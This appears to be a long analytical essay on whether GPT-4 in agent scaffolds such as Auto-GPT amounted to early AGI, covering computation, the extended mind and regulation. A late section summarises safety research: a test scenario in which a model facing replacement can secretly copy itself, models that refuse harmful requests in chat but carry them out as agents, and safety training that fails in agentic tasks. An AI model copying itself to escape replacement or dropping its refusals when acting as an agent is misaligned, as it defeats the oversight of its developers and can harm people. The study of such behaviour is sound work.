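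Bubeck and colleagues chose a psychologists' definition of intelligence that includes planning and learning from experience. GPT-4 fell short on both, so they called it an incomplete AGI. Their conclusion holds only if a system can count as AGI without meeting every part of the definition.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema magazine, October 2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that ChatGPT and its rivals had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, and that people would one day recognise them as "the first true examples of AGI". They compared these systems to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, though it was slow and unreliable by later standards.

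Their essay lists five ways in which these models are general. The models can discuss any topic that people have written about online, do many kinds of task, handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, and converse in dozens of languages. They can also pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, an ability that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig particularly emphasize. The engineers who build a translation program decide in advance what it will do, whereas a user can ask a language model for something its developers never thought of. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", an invented word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters.

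The comparison with ENIAC is a good answer to people who think a first example has to be a good one. But ENIAC was general in a precise sense, because it could run sequences, loops and conditional instructions, and so could in principle carry out any calculation a modern computer can, given enough time and storage. GPT-4 has no comparable guarantee, since more time does not enable it to do everything GPT-5 can do.

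A scaffold provides this guarantee only in a technical sense. *Scaffolded LLMs*, a 2023 post on the risks of such systems, notes that a language model can easily be made to act as a NOR gate, a component from which engineers can build any logic circuit. A scaffolded model can therefore compute anything a computer can, though extremely slowly. However, the scaffold is an ordinary program and could do this without the model. The hard part is working out what to compute. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), doubted that Alan Turing would have applied his idea of a universal machine to intelligence. A universal machine can imitate a cleverer one only if someone gives it the cleverer machine's code, and the intelligence may lie in that code.

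Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), disputed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that these models do well at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in words and testers can score. Marcus and Davis replied that the models could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or obey an instruction not to make things up. They added that the World Wide Web also turned out to be useful for far more than its inventors intended, and nobody calls it an AGI.

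These examples refute the claim about "any information task". They are weaker evidence against the claim that the models are general, since many intelligent people can't play chess. A scaffold could fix some of these failures by passing sums to a calculator and rejecting illegal moves. But it can't fix failures on tasks that nobody has written a checker for, and Marcus and Davis mainly care about reliability on unforeseen tasks.

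In their Noema essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig discussed a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into a million dollars online. They thought that models could already do each part of this in principle, and that models able to plan and carry out the whole job reliably were "likely imminent". Auto-GPT had been available for about six months by then, so even two of the strongest supporters of the AGI label did not think that putting GPT-4 in a loop had solved the problem of planning.

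Breadth alone is also a looser standard for AGI than most people would accept. According to hpc.social's *Robin Sloan- AGI is already here!*, the writer Robin Sloan argued in 2026 that AGI has existed since GPT-3, because "general" is the key word and every earlier AI was trained for a particular purpose. If he is right, AGI arrived almost three years before GPT-4 and did not depend on scaffolds such as Auto-GPT.

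### The human standard

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks start from people instead of machines. Their argument is roughly:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, although none of them is perfect or can do everything.
2. We recognise it in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
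3. By that evidence, current language models have as much breadth and depth as people do.
4. So current language models have general intelligence.

Breadth here means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them. According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, its authors do not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like form or abilities beyond those of people. They see no reason to demand a working body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

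As Johnson explains, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, which they name after the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert tier, requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have passed the first two.

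The "current" models of February 2026 were much stronger than GPT-4. No GPT-4-class model earned a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, and the Turing-test result that Johnson mentions, in which judges took the model for a human 73% of the time, came from the later GPT-4.5. GPT-4 seems to reach the lowest tier as described, so the argument covers it only if that tier is enough. Chen and colleagues come close to accepting that it is when they say that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than today's models provide. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that the claim had been true "for more than two years", which goes back to when GPT-4 was the leading model, but he did not give an argument.

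Some critics objected to judging machines by their behaviour. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input could handle any task done through a keyboard without being at all intelligent. This refutes the idea that the right behaviour is intelligence by definition, but it is much weaker as evidence about real systems. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^400 possible messages of 100 words, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so no real system can store every answer. Maudlin says that size is irrelevant, which is true for his conceptual argument. But a real system that answers well must be doing more than looking up stored answers, and we can't tell from his example whether what it does is intelligence.

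In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argued that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Engineers know that the models they built work by predicting tokens, and he thinks this explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. If he is right, adding a scaffold weakens the case for AGI, since its builders know every line of its code. However, knowing that a model predicts tokens does not explain why it gets one proof right and another wrong. Bergen, on the other side of the debate, admits that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci would accept AGI only if a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. It is hard to see how any machine could meet this condition, and people would fail it too if neuroscience ever fully explained their behaviour.

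Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes a narrower and better objection. Developers train language models to produce text that looks like the work of an intelligent person, so he thinks it is circular to treat such text as proof of intelligence. This seriously weakens the evidence from conversation, which the case for GPT-4 would have to rely on. The objection is weaker when someone can check the result independently. Salvaggio accepts that a machine whose code runs is a working coding machine, and denies only that this makes it intelligent.

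Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), object to inferring general competence from test results. Developers increasingly train models on the tests or on similar material, so a model that scores well may not do as well in a slightly different situation. They also cite a comparison in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was limited or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. This is good evidence that similar answers can come from different ways of judging. They also point out that few firms report meaningful returns from AI, but this evidence is weaker because even a capable technology can take years to pay off.

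Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that language models lack lasting goals and depend on people to set tasks, evaluate the results and correct mistakes. Scaffold builders were trying to remove this dependence. Auto-GPT kept the goal in the model's prompt and had the model check its own work, but users still had to supervise it.

People also disagree about whether a general intelligence needs goals of its own. Chen and colleagues accept that language models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. They answer that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that replies accurately when asked, would still be intelligent. If they are right, GPT-4 does not need a scaffold to be an AGI. Will Conner replied on Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations, and that Chen and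 colleagues mostly assert the opposite. That is a gap in their argument, but it does not prove them wrong. Auto-GPT would partly meet Conner's requirement, because the model generated subgoals, although the user set the overall goal.

Other replies concern the conclusion's wording. Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues start with a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", then reject demands for bodily skills as biased towards humans. Their own standard is based on humans, so they can hardly object to that bias. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog post, notes a shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people associate with science-fiction robots and superintelligence. It also describes human-level intelligence as a complicated mix of abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. A commenter on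 Leiter Reports objected that a person with comparable memory and computing power ought to perform at least as well. They likened the claim to comparing a cannon shot's speed and trajectory with a bird's flight path, then announcing that people had achieved flight.

### Missing parts

In April 2023 Seth Herd, who had spent about twenty years studying how the brain controls its own thinking, made a case that depends on the scaffold. His argument in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* can be put as follows:

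1. Human general intelligence comes from several faculties that make one another more effective.
2. A language model already has one of them, "great automatic language processing", but mainly lacks executive function and episodic memory.
3. A scaffold can supply both.
4. So language models in scaffolds may well develop into AGI.

Executive function is the ability to direct one's own thinking, for example by setting subgoals, noticing a mistake or deciding to stop and think. In an ordinary chat, the user does this work by choosing the goal, judging the reply and trying another prompt if it is poor. Auto-GPT transfers much of this work to the software, which prompts the model to set subgoals and then judge whether it has met each one.

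Episodic memory is the ability to recall specific past events, which Auto-GPT imitates by keeping notes in external memory. Herd expected the two faculties to strengthen each other. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush. An extra call to the model can identify what went wrong, and the scaffold uses the answer to choose which notes to fetch. If the order failed at the checkout, it fetches notes about similar websites. If the agent couldn't find a hairbrush, it fetches notes in which the same item had another name.

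Herd wrote that Auto-GPT had "accomplished little of real use at this early date" and often got stuck or distracted, rather like people with frontal brain damage. He thought there were fairly obvious remedies, such as having the scaffold repeat the main goal to the model more often or prompt it to check whether its recent steps looked repetitive.

These remedies are mostly more calls to the same model. A scaffold can make GPT-4 check its work at the right moment, but GPT-4 still has to recognise the mistake. A 50-step job with a 95% success rate at each step succeeds only about 8% of the time without corrections. That would rise to 28% if the checks caught and repaired half of the errors, and to 78% if they caught and repaired nine in ten. The same loop can therefore be nearly useless or fairly dependable, depending on how well the core model judges its own work. Calling a component "executive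 function" doesn't show that it does the job well.

People raised this objection at the time. *Scaffolded LLMs* assumes that scaffolding is a plausible route to AGI and calls this a very strong assumption. In the discussion under the post, its author put the chance that better scaffolding would produce general intelligence, or at least a system that could improve itself to that level, at between 5% and 25%. One reader agreed that scaffolds might achieve a lot but said he would be very surprised if GPT-4 was strong enough to serve as the core. Another predicted, with more than 50% confidence, that GPT-4 would be enough for roughly human-level AGI in the right scaffold. The prediction had no deadline, so it can't strictly be proved wrong, but nobody has yet built such a scaffold.

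Herd himself leaned towards the sceptical view. In 2024 he explained that he had predicted only that language models could become AGI, and had thought GPT-5 or GPT-6 more likely to do so than GPT-4. He also conceded that useful agents had appeared more slowly than he expected. He thought one possible reason was that GPT-4 was not quite clever enough for the deliberate reasoning that a scaffold was supposed to organise.

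In a footnote to the original post, Herd wrote that GPT-4 already met the intuitive meaning of AGI, "an AI that does a bunch of stuff well enough to be useful", but this claim had nothing to do with scaffolds. He wanted a stricter term for systems that could wipe out humanity, and doubted that adding the missing faculties to the models of 2023 would produce such a system. Herd has since described a language model with those faculties added as a "real" AGI, which suggests that he always considered the bare model at most a loose fit for the word.

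### From GPT-4 to later systems

By 2026, most people who said AGI had arrived meant models much newer than GPT-4, often together with the software around them. *2026: This is AGI*, by investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and calls agents that can work on long tasks "functionally AGI". Its example is an agent that takes 31 minutes to find a candidate for a job. The agent starts with job titles, which prove uninformative, then searches conference talks and social media, and ends with one name and a draft email.

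Sequoia Capital's essay divides this ability into knowledge, reasoning and iteration. It dates knowledge to the training behind ChatGPT in 2022, reasoning to o1 in late 2024, and iteration to coding agents from the few weeks before the essay was published. On that timeline, a GPT-4-class model had only knowledge. Auto-GPT did iterate, but it seldom reached an answer. The essay attributes the improvement since then partly to better harnesses and partly to reinforcement learning, which changes the core model.

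Programmers made similar claims on AI forums. In December 2025, one argued that people in 2010 would have recognised 2025's systems as AGI, and that the definition had since changed. This argument could also support the case for GPT-4, if it would have impressed people in 2010 as much. Others remembered the older standard as the ability to learn any job a person can do, which no language model had met. A software developer added that Claude Opus 4.5 could do perhaps half of his job and was no use for the other half.

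In February 2026 another programmer described Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 as "minimum viable AGI", meaning systems just general enough to deserve the name. His 2018 standard required an AGI to reason about new problems, make plans, achieve goals and attempt most tasks people can do. He thought the two models clearly met the first three conditions, and blamed their harnesses for much of the shortfall on the fourth. He wondered whether he should have made the announcement sooner, perhaps when Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 or Claude Code came out, but he did not suggest GPT-4.

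Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang made their declarations about GPT-6 Astra, a model more than three years newer than GPT-4. Dean Ball claimed in the same period that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI.

Many of these people or their employers stood to gain from such claims. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI is central to how AI companies appeal to investors, citing the "Sparks" report. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer when its researchers wrote that report. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Norvig used to direct research there. Sequoia Capital makes money by investing in technology companies, OpenAI sells access to Astra, and Huang's NVIDIA sells the chips that such models run on. Critics can have a stake too. Marcus founded an AI company and has written six books on AI and the mind. These interests are a good reason to discount the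 statements by Brockman and Huang, which came without a definition or a test, but they don't refute arguments that readers can check for themselves.

The later claims support the case for GPT-4 only if the reasons behind them also apply to it. Sloan and Kirk-Giannini date AGI early enough to include GPT-4, which supports the 2023 claim, though neither argues that a scaffold contributed. Sequoia Capital and the programmer who wrote of "minimum viable AGI" point to abilities that they think appeared only later, so GPT-4 falls short of their standards, though they could still call Auto-GPT a forerunner. Brockman's "we're there" fits either view because it leaves open when AGI arrived. Only Herd's argument made the scaffold essential, and he expected the scaffold to succeed with a stronger model than GPT-4.

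## The case for judging the whole system and not the model alone

Herd credited self-direction and memory to the model and its scaffold together. Someone who judges GPT-4 alone can object that a notes file isn't GPT-4's memory and that a programmer's loop isn't GPT-4's self-control. Herd therefore needs a reason to treat the combination as a candidate for intelligence. One reason comes from computer science, where a model in a loop can solve problems that the same model can't solve in one go. Philosophers have offered others in debates over whether a mind can include a notebook or a rule book. In practice, people also use, test and regulate whole systems. These reasons are independent, so anyone who rejects one still has to answer the others.

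### The limits of a single pass

GPT-4-class models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. To produce one token, a transformer runs the text through each layer once. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but it can't start until the layer below has finished. Developers fix the number of layers before training, so the model takes the same number of consecutive steps per token whether the question is hard or easy.

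Some problems seem to need more consecutive steps as they get bigger. One is finding whether a route exists between two places in a network of one-way streets. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) uses this problem to explain why scaffolds help.

Earlier work showed that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, circuits from a class called TC⁰ can simulate any transformer of fixed depth. A TC⁰ circuit may get wider as the input grows, but not deeper. The route problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, which contains the problems that a computer could solve with very little working memory if it always guessed correctly when it had a choice. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ circuits can't solve every problem in NL, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth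 can solve the route problem in one pass for every possible network.

Letting the model write a few symbols of working first doesn't help. Suppose the input is 1,024 symbols long and the model may write ten symbols, each a 0 or a 1, before it answers. It could write only 1,024 different texts, and a circuit can check all of them side by side. This makes the circuit wider but adds only two levels of depth. The same reasoning covers any working whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length. It fails for longer working because the number of possible texts grows too fast to check them all this way.

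That exception is important because GPT-4 can write hundreds of tokens before it gives an answer, and each one becomes input for the next pass. A model that reasons at length in a chat therefore already has a loop of sorts, and the proof does not count against it.

### A path through six points

A small example shows what a scaffold can add. Six points, A to F, have one-way links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and E→F. The problem is to decide whether a path leads from A to F.

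In Gai and colleagues' set-up, the model's only task is to report whether a link runs from one given point to another. The scaffold carries out breadth-first search, a standard procedure that explores the nearest points first. It keeps a list of points it has reached but not yet explored, and queries the model only about points it hasn't reached.

| Point explored | Links the scaffold checks | Model answers "yes" for | List afterwards |
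|---|---|---|---|
| A | to B, C, D, E, F | B, C | B, C |
| B | to D, E, F | D | C, D |
| C | to E, F | E | D, E |
| D | to F | none | E |
| E | to F | F | search ends |

The search finds the path A→C→E→F in twelve calls. For N points it takes at most N² calls, or 36 here, and its memory use grows only in proportion to N.

Neither the model nor the scaffold could have found the path alone, because the model answered no questions about paths and the scaffold had no information about links. The ability to find paths therefore belongs to the two combined, and a tester who looked only at the model's answers would miss it.

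However, a printed list of links could replace the model here, and the search procedure comes from a textbook. The example proves that a system can solve problems its model can't, but most of the credit seems to belong to whoever wrote the search. The proof also assumes that the model answers every question correctly, and in this example one wrong answer about C→E would hide the only path.

### Can a model absorb its scaffold?

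If scaffolding only brought out an ability that the model already had, training might teach the model to manage without the scaffold. Gai and colleagues tested this by running a model in a scaffold, recording everything it wrote, and training a second model on the recordings.

For competition mathematics, they used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters, and switched off its reasoning mode. Their scaffold arranges calls to the model in a tree. The model first writes several independent solutions, then further calls combine groups of these into new solutions until one is left. The largest tree reduces 64 attempts to 16 combined solutions, then four, then one, for a total of 85 calls.

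The model solved about 31% of the problems by itself and 43.6% in the largest tree. A copy of the same size, trained on the recordings to produce the whole process in one continuous reply, levelled off at about 36%. Training more of the copy's parameters added only 2.2 percentage points. But a four-billion-parameter model that Gai and colleagues trained in the same way did better than the smaller model in its scaffold.

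They had found the same pattern in much smaller models, with about 680,000 parameters, on bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban. A copy of the same size always fell short of the scaffolded model, even when they varied the amount of training data, its format and the length of training, but larger copies caught up. These results make careless training an unlikely explanation for the gap, although every version learned by imitating recorded runs, and another method might work better.

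In a separate test on arithmetic with 20 operations, longer reasoning also closed the gap between a model alone and the same model in a scaffold. Gai and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to write out only part of the calculation and varied how much. Without a scaffold, its accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 steps, and from there it matched the scaffolded version. The scaffold had a verifier that checked each proposed step perfectly, which Auto-GPT lacked.

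The mathematics result is good evidence that a scaffold can add something that is hard to train into a model of the same size. It doesn't directly test the proof about single passes, because one continuous reply takes thousands of passes. More parameters or longer reasoning produced the same improvement, so a scaffold seems to be only one of several ways to give a model more computation.

How much a scaffold adds also depends on the model. Gai and colleagues tried the same kind of tree on QED-Nano, a four-billion-parameter model specially trained for olympiad proofs. No tree of up to seven calls gave a clear gain, though one with 40 calls did. The problems came from the model's own training set, which may have left less room for improvement. Still, GPT-4 might not gain the same 12 or 13 points as a model that is probably hundreds of times smaller.

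### Memory and universal computation

The context window also limits the model, because only a finite number of texts fit into it. A model that always gives the same reply to the same text is therefore equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Such a machine cannot, for example, check whether the brackets balance in arbitrarily long texts.

External memory removes this limit, as Schuurmans (2023) proved for Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. A computationally universal machine is general in the sense that ENIAC was, because it can run any program given enough time and memory. Schuurmans used the standard method of proof, which is to make the system imitate a machine already known to be universal. That machine has only 15 internal states and reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape.

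Schuurmans's scaffold is a short loop around a dictionary of named values, one of which is the next prompt. On each turn, the loop fills in that prompt with other values from the dictionary, sends it to the model, finds instructions such as "set this entry to 1" in the reply, and updates the dictionary. The reply also determines which prompt comes next. He allowed the code around the model to do only simple pattern-matching, so that nobody could say the code was the universal part.

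The tiny machine's next action depends only on its state and the symbol it is reading. In state A, for example, it responds to a 0 by writing 0, moving right and going to state B. Its 15 states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state acts the same way on both symbols, which leaves 29 cases. Without changing the model's weights, Schuurmans set it to always pick its most probable token and tested it on all 29 cases, and every reply was correct. If every step is right, a run of any length is right, so the whole system can imitate the tiny machine and therefore any computer.

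In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) did without the pattern-matching code, which they thought had weakened this result by doing some of the computation. They used gemini-1.5-pro-001, roughly a GPT-4-class model, and appended its output to the end of a growing text while the context window moved along it. With one fixed prompt, the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system.

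Even the later proof is about a model plus a very thin scaffold, so it doesn't remove the argument for judging the scaffold as well. Although the model appears to need no external memory, the growing text does the same job as a Turing machine's endless tape, and some program has to store the part that doesn't fit in the context window.

### The natural-language computer

Millidge (2023), in *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, used similar ideas to explain why Auto-GPT and programs like it were more than toys. He compared the model to a computer's processor, the context window to its working memory, and the vector database to its disk. Tools are like the drivers that connect a computer to printers and screens, and the scaffold's code, which chains model calls together, is the program. But this computer processes text instead of bits, so it can do jobs that people can describe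 in a sentence but can't easily write as code.

On this view, judging the model alone makes little sense. A processor with no memory, disk or program does nothing useful, and people who buy a computer care what the whole machine can do. Millidge also suggested measuring performance in operations, where one operation is a task that takes about 100 tokens of output. GPT-4 performed roughly one per second in April 2023, while GPT-3.5 Turbo was about ten times faster.

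Millidge acknowledged that language models are less reliable than the processors he compared them to. Engineers can build enormous programs on a processor because it gives the same correct result every time, which a language model doesn't. Summarising a document, for example, is a basic operation for many scaffolds, but there is no single correct summary, and the quality varies with the model and the prompt. He thought that long chains of model calls would need something like the error-correcting codes that repair damaged data in ordinary computers. In 2023 nobody had a general method of this kind for text.

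### Universality is cheap

The best objection to the argument from computation is that universality is very easy to achieve and has little to do with competence. Logic gates can be built from many materials besides a language model. The *'computability' directory* on gwern.net lists Hull and Zakharevich's *Flat Origami Is Turing Complete* (2023), so in principle even folded paper can compute anything a computer can.

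A universal system can also be too slow to be useful. In the construction that Schuurmans and colleagues used, moving one place to the right on a tape of n symbols takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 steps. For a tape of 100 symbols, this smallest part of a calculation takes 980,201 calls to the model, or more than eleven days at one call per second.

Schuurmans gives an even better example. His system could in principle run a program that plays chess at world-champion level, but he couldn't get its core model to handle "if … then … else" reliably, a construction that beginners learn in their first week of programming. He had to reduce every condition to a plain "if … then". He described the model's behaviour as "brittle" and found that some other models failed.

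The computational argument is still useful against the objection that GPT-4 can't be generally intelligent because it has a fixed number of layers and a limited context window. Whatever that objection shows about the bare model, it doesn't apply to a system with a loop and external memory. The system's memory is finite, but so is every physical machine's. A laptop is strictly a finite automaton too, and hardly anybody counts that against it. Answering the objection doesn't show that the system is capable, though, and it may still do badly at nearly everything.

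### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have argued about a similar question for people. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, claims that a mind can include objects outside the body. Its best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because his notebook serves the same function as her memory.

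Clark and Chalmers didn't think that every reference book becomes part of its reader's mind. Otto uses the notebook constantly, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry at some point in the past, though they were less sure that this was necessary.

A model with a notes file meets these conditions to different degrees. If the scaffold copies the whole file into every prompt, the model depends on it more constantly than Otto does on his notebook. A vector database is a poorer match, because the relevant passage may never reach the model. Trust isn't a problem. False notes can mislead an agent, but a wrong address in the notebook would mislead Otto too. Past acceptance is the hardest condition to apply, because a scaffold may store web text that the model never assessed, and it isn't clear that a language model accepts anything in the way Otto does.

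If Otto remembers the address, a GPT-4 agent with a dependable notes file probably has a memory too, even though the notes lie outside the weights. But this tells us very little about how intelligent the agent is. The notebook restored one of Otto's faculties, and he still had most of the others, including the ability to plan, judge evidence and notice his own mistakes. GPT-4 was weak in several of these.

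*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) takes a practical lesson from Clark and Chalmers, that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance, without committing to the larger claim about minds. Its example is a shopping list, which replaces a hard task (recalling what to buy) with an easy one (recognising it on a list) without enlarging anyone's memory. A notes file does the same for a model, which then only has to use a line in its prompt rather than produce the fact from its weights.

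### Coupling is not constitution

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected to the notebook argument in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work. They accept that Otto and his notebook are closely connected, but deny that this makes the notebook part of his thinking. For example, they compare the pair to a thermostat, in which a metal strip expands and switches the heating on and off. The strip and the heater constantly affect each other, but the expansion happens only in the strip.

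This warning is useful when applied to agents. Sending a sum to a calculator doesn't show that GPT-4 can do the sum, and returning the right passage doesn't show that a vector database is thinking. People who say that a scaffold "gives GPT-4 a memory" need to show more than that GPT-4 often reads from the database.

Adams and Aizawa also proposed a test for what counts as cognitive. They argue that real thoughts have meaning in their own right, while marks in a notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them. This test would exclude a notes file, but it might also exclude the model, because philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a language model has meaning of its own. The test therefore gives no clear reason to draw the boundary around the model alone.

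Adams and Aizawa's objection also doesn't rule out a weaker claim, that the ability to finish a two-day research job could belong to GPT-4 and its notes together, even if the notes do no thinking. In the same way, a car's speed belongs to the whole car, even though its wheels burn no fuel. Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, and for these the weaker claim is enough. Anyone who thinks that AGI requires a mind needs the stronger claim that the notes are part of the thinking, and Adams and Aizawa's objection to that claim is a serious one.

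### The Chinese Room

In his Chinese Room thought experiment, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with an English rule book for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. Because he would be running the program without understanding any Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

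According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and it is the whole system of man, rule book, paper and stored characters that understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system, which might understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

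In a scaffolded agent, the core model takes the place of the man in Searle's Chinese room, and the scaffold supplies the instructions and the paper. The systems reply applies here because a whole can have abilities that none of its parts has, as the path search did. So even if GPT-4 forgets everything between calls, it doesn't follow that the agent does too.

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner explores using language models as components of larger cognitive architectures rather than as complete general intelligences. As components, they might serve some of the functions that inner speech serves for people. If that is the right role for them, asking whether GPT-4 alone is an AGI is a bit like asking whether a person's inner speech is intelligent.

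The systems reply is about where understanding could be located in a room that answers perfectly, so it gives no reason to credit a system whose answers are poor. Searle stipulated perfect performance, and Auto-GPT never came near that. The reply can still be used to defend a successful agent against the complaint that its core model is limited.

In Gai and colleagues' training experiments, copies were trained to do something like memorising Searle's rule book, and copies of the same size couldn't learn the whole procedure. A real model may therefore have to become considerably bigger before it can do the work of the whole system. This doesn't refute Searle, because he can imagine a man with as much memory as he likes.

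### What people use, test and regulate

Very few people use a bare model, since even ChatGPT has a thin scaffold. Someone who asks whether GPT-4 can replace a research assistant is asking about the whole product that would do the job.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. GPT-4 is a model in this sense, and GPT-4 in Auto-GPT is a system. The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, apply to systems, while providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

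However, supporters of judging the whole system can't simply cite this law, because it locates generality in the model. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. It defines a general-purpose *system* as one that is built on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. But the criteria for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk include the tools it has access to, so the Act takes some account of what surrounds a model even when assessing the model itself.

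METR measures time horizons by running models inside agent scaffolds, so its figures describe the model and scaffold together. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) attribute every result to a configured system S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which it acts, and U is the user or institution that gives it the task and the authority to do it. They point out that "model performance" is often a property of the system, because changing the available commands or feedback can change the outcome while the weights stay the same.

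Zhu and Cai also distinguish several ways an agent can improve. It may choose better actions with the same tools, it may have more tools, or its builders may get better at authorising, checking and reversing its actions. Auto-GPT clearly had more tools than GPT-4 alone, but there is much less evidence that it chose better actions, and its work was harder to check.

### Why a bare model's answers may mislead

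Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model alone is not a reliable guide to the agent built from it. They criticize a common kind of safety test in which testers describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do.

In one example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it has the opportunity to copy itself secretly. The question is whether it will do so. An agent in that situation would instead receive colleagues' messages about lunch, a cheerful email about the new version, a fire-safety policy and a list of files. The agent would have to infer from this material that there was a decision to make, and copying itself would take a series of commands instead of a one-word answer.

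The agent also sees the results of its actions and adjusts to them, and its scaffold may give it old notes or prompt it to make plans. So the two cases differ in their inputs, their possible outputs, the length of the exchange and the processing in between, and each difference could change the behaviour.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite several experiments in which a model's behavior changed with its context. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave standard safety training to a badly behaved model. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. Other researchers found that models make more mistakes when their earlier replies contain mistakes. That last result matters for competence as well as safety, because a model can do worse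 on a long job than its error rate on single questions would suggest.

A scaffold can improve results, but the reason for the improvement matters. In one experiment, a model with tools correctly answered 27.3% of a set of questions about dates, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools and 0.8% for a larger one. The system did better only because one of its tools was a calendar, which let it look up today's date.

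Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, and they focus mainly on how agents tend to behave, not on how able they are. Their evidence supports the modest conclusion that testers who want to know what an agent will do should test the agent.

Even that doesn't show that the intelligence belongs to the whole system. Testers may need to describe something to make sense of a score even though it isn't part of what the score measures. A student's exam result depends on the questions, the time limit and the noise in the room, so a careful report would mention all of them, but the room isn't part of the student. Similarly, Zhu and Cai's formula includes the environment and the user, and it would be odd to say that a web page or a customer is part of an artificial intelligence.

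Judging whole systems also makes verdicts much less general. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that outsiders can put a model into many different scaffolds, most of which its developer doesn't control. If a bare model's answers don't predict an agent's behaviour, one agent's behaviour may not predict another's either. The question of whether "GPT-4 in a scaffold" is early AGI may then have no single answer, and we may need separate verdicts for each system, such as Auto-GPT in April 2023 or a particular coding agent in 2026.

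### Where does the system end?

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the idea of judging whole systems to groups of agents in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They suggested that general ability might first appear in a group of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself, and called this "patchwork AGI". One agent might be good at finding data, another at writing code and another at checking contracts, and together they could do what no single agent could. They worry about safety because tests of individual agents could miss an ability that exists only when the agents work together.

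The hypothesis is reasonable, since companies already do things that none of their employees could do alone. It differs from adding up the separate successes of unrelated programs, because the agents in a patchwork would pass work to one another.

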